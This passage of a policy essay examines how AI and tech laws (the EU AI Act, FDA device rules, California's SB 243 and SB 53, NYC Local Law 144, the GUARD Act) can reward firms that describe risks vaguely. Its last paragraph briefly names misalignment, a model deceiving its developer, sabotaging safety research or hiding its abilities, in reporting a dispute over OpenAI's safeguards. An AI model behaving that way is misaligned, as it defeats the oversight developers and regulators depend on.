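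Suppose Larkfield and Morrow both know that their models tend to underrate applicants who write in a second language. Larkfield's documentation allows schools to adapt the model for admissions, so Larkfield must tell them about the flaw and let them test for it, or face a fine. Morrow's documentation forbids such adaptation, so this article doesn't require Morrow to tell a school anything, even if the school adapts the model anyway. (Both firms have separate duties to document their general-purpose models for businesses that build on them.) The firm that acknowledges the use has more duties, and the omnibus widened the difference by making those duties more detailed and enforceable.

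The defense of purpose-based rules is only partly right here. Morrow's prohibition will deter some schools, which is a benefit. But the schools it doesn't deter most need to know about the flaw, and they may not hear about it or even realize that they have become providers. In the same article, which CEE Legal Matters carried from the news service MLex, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry warned that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" for companies. One employee who screens job applications with an assistant whose terms forbid it might expose the employer to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

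Buyers might correct some of this. Savova says that the most advanced customers already look at acceptable-use policies when they negotiate, and a university that wants help with admissions has a reason to choose Larkfield. The Commission could do more in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25, by requiring the same consistency across all materials that its draft on classification requires. It would be better still to make providers disclose known flaws to anyone who builds on their system, even for uses the providers don't approve of, but that would need another amendment.

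#### A ban that doesn't depend on the label

The omnibus also shows how to draft a rule that providers can't avoid by describing a system modestly. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers any system whose design or abilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent the output and correct reported misuse.

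A provider that sells such a system as a photo editor still breaks the law. Candor does a provider little harm, because one that finds the problem and fixes it stays within the rule. A provider that publishes the problem without fixing it has supplied evidence against itself, but it deserves the consequences. A rival that doesn't know about the problem can also break the rule, because the standard is what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

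### Therapy chatbots and American medical-device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines that intent as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling, so private motives don't matter. Their advertising, their spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show this intent.

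Unlike the EU definition, the regulation also allows intent to be shown by circumstances in which people use a product, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose that the maker neither labels nor advertises it for. The FDA narrowed this in 2021, so a firm with an authorized device doesn't intend a new use solely because it knows that doctors are using the device that way. But the exception doesn't mention products that were never authorized, or people who use a product without a doctor.

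On paper, American regulators can look past a disclaimer, as the defense of purpose-based rules requires. But this power creates a problem for candid firms, because what they publish can be used to prove what they knew. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant around 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is valuable to doctors and researchers, but it is also a written record that OpenAI knows people in crisis use ChatGPT, and a rival that never counted has no such record.

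#### What the 2026 guidance changed

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of software that it mostly does not regulate. The general wellness guidance covers low-risk products that their makers intend only to support a healthy lifestyle. A maker can say that its app helps people manage stress, but if it says that the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers the app.

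The revision made the label matter more for wearable sensors. In July 2025 the FDA had warned the fitness band maker Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the agency looked past that label because it considered blood pressure readings inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure. Under the guidance as revised six months later, a noninvasive wearable can report blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use and meets some other conditions, such as validating readings that resemble clinical ones. That gives companies more freedom to sell useful products.

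The other guidance concerns *clinical decision support*, software that gives recommendations to doctors and other health professionals. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The revision relaxed the policy for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. To qualify for the exclusion, a maker has to explain how the software works and where its data are weak, so a franker label helps a firm avoid regulation here. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, as a therapy chatbot does.

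#### Woebot and the general chatbots

In 2017, the psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot, a chatbot that led users through cognitive behavioral therapy exercises with replies its staff had written in advance. In a small trial that year, 70 young adults received either Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group reported a larger drop in depression symptoms.

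Woebot's maker wanted to offer treatment, so it sought FDA authorization. In 2021 the agency gave the company's program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sales. The company closed its app on June 30, 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that it did so largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate newer language models.

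Meanwhile, many people were talking to ChatGPT and similar assistants about the same problems. Those assistants compose their replies as they go, so nobody can check them in advance, as Woebot's staff could check Woebot's. Their makers didn't claim to treat depression and didn't need authorization. Through the end of 2025, the FDA had not treated any general chatbot as a medical device on the basis of how people used it.

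Woebot and ChatGPT are very different products, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the label. If anything, the difference makes the result look worse, since the more predictable system faced the heavier requirements. But Woebot is weaker evidence than it may seem that candor hurts a firm. The FDA didn't close the app, which had run for eight years without authorization. Woebot needed authorization to sell a treatment that doctors could prescribe and insurers might pay for. Free competitors also kept improving, and a company with strong sales might have persisted with the application.

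The defense of purpose-based rules justifies what the FDA asked of Woebot. A patient with postpartum depression might put off seeing a doctor because the maker of an authorized product promised it would treat her, so the product should have to work. The same defense doesn't justify leaving general chatbots alone, because their users were never promised treatment. To regulate those chatbots, the FDA would have to rely on how people actually use them, as 21 CFR 801.4 seems to allow.

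The FDA has understandable reasons for holding back. If a company's knowledge of how people use its product were enough to make that product a medical device, a search engine would be one, and so perhaps would an online forum where people discuss their illnesses. Penalizing that knowledge would also give chatbot makers a reason not to count their users in crisis. The FDA could reduce that risk by relying on evidence it collects in the same way from every large provider, and by giving no extra weight to a firm's own published estimates. Some states have instead passed laws specifically for therapy and companion chatbots.

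### Declared automation levels in California

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, under a standard from SAE International, a professional body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver takes over on request. At Level 4 it needs no human within a defined area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. A system's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, so nobody can determine it just by watching the car drive.

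Most of California's requirements start at Level 3. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test a system at Level 3 or above on public roads, and further permits to test without a driver and to offer the vehicles to the public. Test permits have required companies to use trained drivers, report every collision within ten days, and file yearly counts of *disengagements*, the times when a human or the system ended automated driving. The DMV has since moved to replace those yearly counts with more frequent and detailed reports. State law excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive without a person's active control or monitoring, so a Level 2 system needs none of these permits.

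#### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its system as Level 4 and holds the permits that classification requires. It also needed approval from California's Public Utilities Commission before it could charge passengers for driverless rides. Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving, which steers, turns and changes lanes on city streets. The company classified it as Level 2 in letters to the DMV that became public in 2021. Tesla's customers can therefore use the feature throughout California without a permit and without anyone reporting disengagements. Tesla also held a test permit, but it reported only about 12 miles of autonomous driving under that permit for 2019.

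Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, while a Tesla owner has to watch the road, so Waymo doesn't have heavier duties merely because it is franker. If Tesla's system needs supervision, Level 2 is also an honest label, since Tesla admits a limitation by using it.

A closer comparison is between a Tesla customer and a Waymo employee testing a car from the driver's seat. Both supervise software that does nearly all the driving. The employee has special training and Waymo has to report on the testing, while the Tesla customer may have no special training and the DMV receives no comparable report. The law treats them differently because Waymo says it is developing a car that needs no driver. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said for years that customers' cars will eventually need no driver either. Since the level depends on design intent, the DMV could count those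 statements as evidence against the Level 2 label. It announced in January 2022 that it was reconsidering its approach, but through 2025 it had not required permits for customers' cars.

Tesla's labels also make it harder to argue that a company's claims shape how people use its product. Tesla told regulators that drivers must supervise the software, but sold it under a name that suggested something closer to the opposite. The DMV pursued this as false advertising and found in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. After Tesla changed its marketing, the DMV dropped a threatened suspension of the company's sales license in February 2026. Drivers now get a more accurate description, which should make them more careful, but the case didn't add any permit or reporting duties for the software.

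#### Uber's refusal of a permit

Uber tested the power of a label more directly in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos and refused to apply for a test permit. Each car had an employee behind the wheel. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the program, argued that the rules covered cars that could drive without someone monitoring them. Uber's cars still needed monitoring, he said, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla.

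Twenty other companies already had permits for cars that also carried human test drivers. The DMV rejected Uber's argument and revoked the registrations of its 16 cars a week after the service began. The permit cost only $150, so Uber probably cared more about the public reports or the principle. It moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit, and returned to California with a permit in March 2017.

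This case supports the defense well. The DMV compared Uber's cars with similar ones, ignored the convenient description and applied the same rule to all of them. Uber made this easier by publicly calling its cars "self-driving". A company that quietly described the same Volvos as having advanced driver assistance might have gone unnoticed for longer, which suggests that the DMV succeeded partly because of Uber's publicity.

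A federal reporting order relies less on how a company describes its cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones, so both Tesla and Waymo have to file. The declared level still matters, because companies have to report less serious crashes only for systems at Level 3 and above. But Tesla has to report a fatal crash involving its Level 2 software even though the driver was supposed to be in charge.

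## Do product categories such as "companion chatbot" or "hiring tool" avoid the problem?

Lawmakers who don't want to rely on a maker's stated purpose can regulate a type of product instead. The law defines the product, lists exclusions, and imposes duties on whoever sells or uses it. This works well for elevators, which everyone can recognize. It is harder with AI, because the same language model can be used as a companion, a tutor or a recruiter's assistant.

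A product category avoids penalizing firms for candor only if its definition doesn't depend on how the firm describes its product. Some definitions depend on what the product does, some on what a reasonable user would take it to be, and some on how the firm presents it. The best-known American examples mix all three. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would keep minors away from them. Illinois and Utah passed laws on AI therapy in 2025. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and Colorado's AI Act covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

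| Law or bill | Words that decide coverage | What coverage depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | What the product does, though one exclusion depends on how people use it |
| GUARD Act, October 2025 text | "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or therapy | The maker's design aims |
| GUARD Act, May 2026 text | "persistent responses suggesting affection", or a persona that "holds itself out" as a character | What the product does in conversation |
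| Illinois, therapy law | "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy | What the product does or how the firm presents it |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | "a supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe" | How the firm presents it or what a reasonable user would think |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making" | How much weight the employer gives it |
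| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Whether the product's output could change the decision |

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion, except where an exemption applies.

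Larkfield and Morrow would therefore both have duties under SB 243, although only Larkfield has reported that lonely users treat its model as a friend. Morrow's silence doesn't protect it much in practice, because anyone can open an account, talk to its chatbot for a week, and show that it keeps up a friendship. Proving that a model can break into computers takes far more skill. SB 243 also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court can overrule a firm that wrongly decided its product was not a companion.

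The exclusions are less consistent. One exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The word "only" makes this narrow, but the operator knows much more than anyone else about how people use its bot. Larkfield's own report would defeat its claim to this exclusion, while Morrow could make the same claim until someone produced conversations that contradicted it. The exclusion for video games is better drafted. It covers a character that talks only about the game and "cannot" discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, and a player can check this by asking about them.

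Other drafters have based exemptions on how a system is advertised or packaged. A California child-safety proposal exempted systems "marketed as efficiency tools", according to the trade publication Government Technology, so a firm could try to qualify by rewriting its website. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that five of six similar state bills exempted chatbots housed within another service. Under those five bills, a chatbot could be covered on its own website but exempt inside a search engine. Google publicly supported three of the six bills. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

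SB 243 also penalizes firms for learning their users' ages. An operator has extra duties toward a user it "knows is a minor", including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. If Larkfield studies its users and identifies thousands of 14-year-olds, it has to send them reminders. Morrow, which has just as many but never checks their ages, avoids this duty. The definition of a companion chatbot treats the two firms equally, so the difference comes from the knowledge requirement.

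From July 2027, every operator must also report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A firm that volunteers an estimate of its users in crisis, as OpenAI did, will no longer be the only one with a number on record. An operator that detects crises well will still report more referrals than one that misses them. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should reduce that difference but probably won't remove it.

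#### The GUARD Act's change of wording

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. In late June, the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote. The committee had replaced the bill's entire text, and the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions.

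The original defined an AI companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. A firm could have argued that it had designed its chatbot for homework and cited its product page as evidence. The new definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. It can show persistent affection toward the user or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or it can keep up a persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. "Holds itself out" describes the chatbot's own behavior rather than the firm's marketing, so a website that plays down companionship shouldn't help.

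The committee also rewrote a criminal provision that could have severely penalized firms for disclosing risks. The first version made it an offense to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk of" soliciting minors to engage in sexual conduct. Almost any chatbot poses some such risk, and a firm that had published a risk assessment would have documented that it knew. The new version applies to chatbots that actually engage minors in sexual conduct or show them sexual material. A firm that finds this happening and keeps selling the product could still be prosecuted, but a general warning about the risk would no longer come close to proving the offense.

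### Therapy chatbots

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy".

A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for anxiety clearly breaks this law, but one that sells the same chatbot as a self-help guide can try to claim the exemption. The state could answer that a program that replies to a person's troubles isn't "material". It could also argue that the chatbot provides therapy whatever its maker calls it, since the law covers providing therapy as well as advertising it.

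Illinois law, like the FDA's intended-use rule, gives firms a reason to avoid the word "therapy." But the FDA can authorize an openly therapeutic product that works, while Illinois bars even licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so good trial results wouldn't make the product legal there.

In Utah, a firm gains less by describing its product modestly. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot that holds conversations similar to those with a licensed therapist if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. Suppose Morrow has never mentioned mental health, but its chatbot spends an hour taking a user through exercises for panic attacks. A reasonable person might well believe that the chatbot can help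 with panic attacks, and Morrow would then have the same duties as a firm that advertised this.

Presentation still matters somewhat, because advertisements and disclaimers affect what people reasonably believe. A prominent notice that the chatbot is not a therapist might help Morrow, but less if the chatbot then behaves like one. The law also excludes tools that only provide scripted output, so it probably would not have covered Woebot, whose replies were prewritten.

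Utah requires a supplier to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to label any advertising in its conversations, and bars it from selling users' health information or what they type. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* that the legislation also includes provisions for suppliers that comply with its requirements for a written chatbot policy. Because Utah's duties are modest, a firm has little reason to hide what its product is for.

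### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has produced the best evidence of what happens when firms classify themselves. Employers that use a covered tool must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it, and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

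The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies only to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule defines this phrase narrowly. Software meets the definition only if an employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

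If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25%, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the law may no longer apply, even though the software is the same. Few employers use exact weights, though, and many just let recruiters look at a ranking. An outsider can't see how closely the recruiters follow it. An employer that calls the ranking "one input among many" can decide that it doesn't need an audit, but it has to pay for one if it admits that its recruiters nearly always follow the ranking.

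SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the first version of the law covered most such tools, but its drafters narrowed the scope late in the process.

#### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a determined job seeker would. The researchers compiled a list of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and some employers already known to have posted audits. They removed those with no likely connection to New York and drew 391 at random from the rest. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

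Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted audits, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit might not use such software, might give it too little weight for the law to apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere obscure. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices directly to applicants, and the students didn't apply for jobs. Other employers may never have heard of the law, or may have decided to hide a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is the problem of null compliance that *The California Report* warned about.

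The employers' replies suggest that self-classification explains part of the gap. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, and 26 replies are too few to represent the whole sample. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The published results look suspiciously good. An *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Federal officials have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level. They also said that some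 clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios before the students began searching.

An employer with a poor audit result has a strong reason to keep it private. Failing to post an audit costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, according to the researchers, while a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the audit could cost much more. The lawsuit risk comes from discrimination law, not from the scope of Local Law 144, but an employer can avoid both the audit and the evidence it might create by deciding that its software doesn't substantially assist anyone.

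The sample mostly represents employers that hire graduates, and the students searched only four months after enforcement began. More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they knew of by early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. That is few for a city of New York's size, although nobody knows how many employers should have posted a report.

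#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. According to the comptroller's summary, which the news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

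City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

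By searching more thoroughly, the auditors found 17 possible violations, many of which the city had missed. They remain only possible violations because proving one usually requires knowing how much weight the employer gave the software. Better searching therefore solves only part of the problem, because the law's wording still makes the outcome depend on information the employer holds.

The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may have become stricter. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees but doesn't change which tools Local Law 144 covers.

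#### A lower bar in Colorado and Illinois

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers a system that makes a consequential decision or is "a substantial factor" in one. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. A score with 35% of the weight would easily meet that test, even if the interview counted just as much. The employer still knows its own process best, but it would have to argue that the score couldn't have changed any result, which is much harder than arguing that something else mattered equally. Legislators have since amended the act, first by delaying its start date to June 2026.

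Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses of it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The notice requirement applies whether or not the software outweighs other criteria, so an employer can't avoid it by giving the software less weight.

### One chatbot with three labels

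Suppose Larkfield sells the same chatbot on three websites. It markets the chatbot as a companion for lonely people on the first, a tutor for 14-year-olds on the second, and a general assistant on the third. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, answers warmly, and will discuss anything, but it has no name or invented character.

Under SB 243, all three versions meet the basic definition because they can sustain a relationship. Larkfield might argue that people use the tutor "only" for productivity, but a student who tells it about feeling lonely would undermine that argument. The label affects Larkfield's duties more than whether the law covers the product. Larkfield sells the tutor to minors, so it knows that the users are minors and has to send them break reminders. The assistant may have just as many 14-year-old users, but Larkfield has no such duty toward them until it learns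 their ages.

Under the May 2026 text of the GUARD Act, the label matters even less and the consequences are much greater. If a student tells the tutor for weeks about being bullied, and it responds like a concerned friend, it probably qualifies as an AI companion, whereas under the original text Larkfield could have argued that it had designed the tutor for algebra. The other two versions probably qualify too if they respond the same way. Larkfield would then have to verify that every user was an adult. The companion might lose few customers, since lonely adults could still use it, but the tutor would lose its whole market.

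Larkfield could keep selling the tutor by making it decline personal conversations and refer students to an adult. That would change the product and not just its label, which is roughly what the bill's sponsors want. It would also mean that some children no longer get a sympathetic reply when they are upset.

### What broader wording costs

Definitions based on observable behavior depend least on how firms present their products. The most direct example is Illinois's proposed *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*, which would cover software capable of sustaining a long-term, one-on-one conversational relationship, "irrespective of how the system is marketed or labeled". Utah's reasonable-person test is slightly weaker because marketing influences what people believe. New York City's test is the weakest because it depends on a fact that only the employer can readily see.

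Broad definitions have the disadvantage of covering products nobody was worried about. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. EFF similarly objected that the GUARD Act's definitions could cover customer service bots and search summaries. The committee's new definition of a companion is narrower than the one EFF criticized, but it still covers many general assistants.

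How much this matters depends on the duties. A tutoring company that SB 243 covers unnecessarily has to write and publish a suicide-prevention protocol, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and send reminders to users it knows are minors. These are light burdens for a product that teenagers talk to every day. Under the GUARD Act, the same company would lose its customers. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the bill amounts to a ban on chatbots for minors and leaves parents out of the decision. A behavior test suits California's duties better than it suits the GUARD Act's ban, although legislators may later attach heavier consequences to a definition they wrote for light ones. Another California bill, SB 1119, would reuse SB 243's definition in new rules about harm from companion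 chatbots, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Lawmakers can narrow a category without relying on labels by writing observable features into the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York State's companion law refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and start conversations unprompted, while SB 243 does not. Such criteria exclude more products that are harmless, but a firm can escape the law by removing one feature and keeping the rest of the companion's behavior.

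For hiring tools, *Null Compliance* suggests covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then pay for audits of scores they barely look at. That cost seems acceptable, because under the current wording even the city often can't tell which employers need an audit.

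## When published safety promises become binding, does the firm that promised more owe more?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, so what a firm says affects its legal duties even though it doesn't affect whether the law covers the firm. A developer that makes precise promises is legally bound to precise duties and has more commitments it could violate than one that promises very little. The law penalizes broken promises rather than warnings, but the two are hard to separate because a firm can't promise a safeguard against a danger without naming the danger.

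### How voluntary promises became law

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks.

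Nobody could fine a company for breaking the Seoul promise. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that xAI did not publish a reasonably complete framework until August 2025, six months after its own deadline.

SB 53 made promises like these enforceable in California from January 2026. The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, which sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum was $10 million in earlier drafts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030,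 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Anthropic supported the bill partly because it required little that was new. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS likewise finds that, across the states, modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

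Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which could greatly affect how detailed a framework has to be.

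From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's framework requirements, and to give the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine says the framework requirements themselves take effect the same month.

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do it. Signatories must write a safety and security framework that defines the levels of risk they will and won't accept, and send it to the AI Office. They must all examine the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that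 evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter, with some ready-made wording and some placeholders.

A provider that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office how it does so. Promising less therefore doesn't reduce what the provider owes under the Act. In California, promising less can reduce what a developer owes, because the developer's own document sets most of its duty.

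### What the law fixes and what the firm fills in

The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each of SB 53's ten topics, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists in full. That wording gives the developer a lot of discretion.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | The framework describes how the developer defines and assesses them | Which abilities count, and how much of them is too much |
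| Tests | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model | The tasks, the number of attempts and the passing score |
| Safeguards | The framework describes how the developer applies them in light of the results | Which safeguards, how strong, and whether a release waits for them |
| Outside assessors | The framework describes how the developer uses them | Whom to hire, and apparently whether to hire anyone |
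| Changes | The developer reviews the framework yearly, and publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days | What to change, and when |

Other topics include protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to serious incidents, and managing the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer must address every topic, but it can say very little about each. The law firm Davis Polk warns clients that SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a developer to comply with any practice it describes, which creates "an additional source of compliance risk".

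### Two frameworks and one release

Suppose Larkfield and Morrow, the invented firms with identical models and $900 million each in revenue, write frameworks under SB 53. Larkfield writes, "Before we release a model that completes at least 50 of our 100 cyberattack tasks, within ten attempts at each, we will install a filter that blocks working attack code." Morrow writes that it will "consider appropriate measures" if testing indicates elevated cyber capability.

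Both firms run the same 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and both models complete 60. At each firm, the managers learn that the filter would also block many harmless programming requests. They decide not to install it and release the model. Both firms then publish the score and say truthfully that they installed no filter.

Larkfield has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. Morrow has kept to its own, since its managers did consider a filter. Both models pose the same danger to the public, and Larkfield faces a possible penalty only because it had said in advance what it thought a responsible firm should do.

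The fine is small for Larkfield, which earns $1 million in less than ten hours and could lose far more than that by holding the model back for a month. The total might be higher, because the statute doesn't specify whether each day without the filter counts as a separate violation. A public finding that Larkfield broke a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine. A company lawyer comparing the two drafts would prefer Morrow's in any case, because it is free to write and very hard to breach.

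Morrow could also be penalized, because SB 53 covers developers that fail to publish a "compliant document". The attorney general could argue that "consider appropriate measures" doesn't describe how Morrow applies safeguards in light of its test results. That argument seems reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on how much detail the law requires. Larkfield's breach would be much easier to prove than a violation by Morrow.

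SB 53 would also have let Larkfield delete the sentence before releasing the model, provided that it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This option reduces the legal risk of promising a lot, but a promise then protects the public only while the firm still wants to keep it.

A precise framework also creates breaches that hardly matter. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The policy was voluntary at the time, but in a binding framework the late tests could be a violation, although presumably one with a small penalty. A firm that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no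 missed deadline to disclose.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known test of these duties so far began on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

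Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against *misalignment*, which here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

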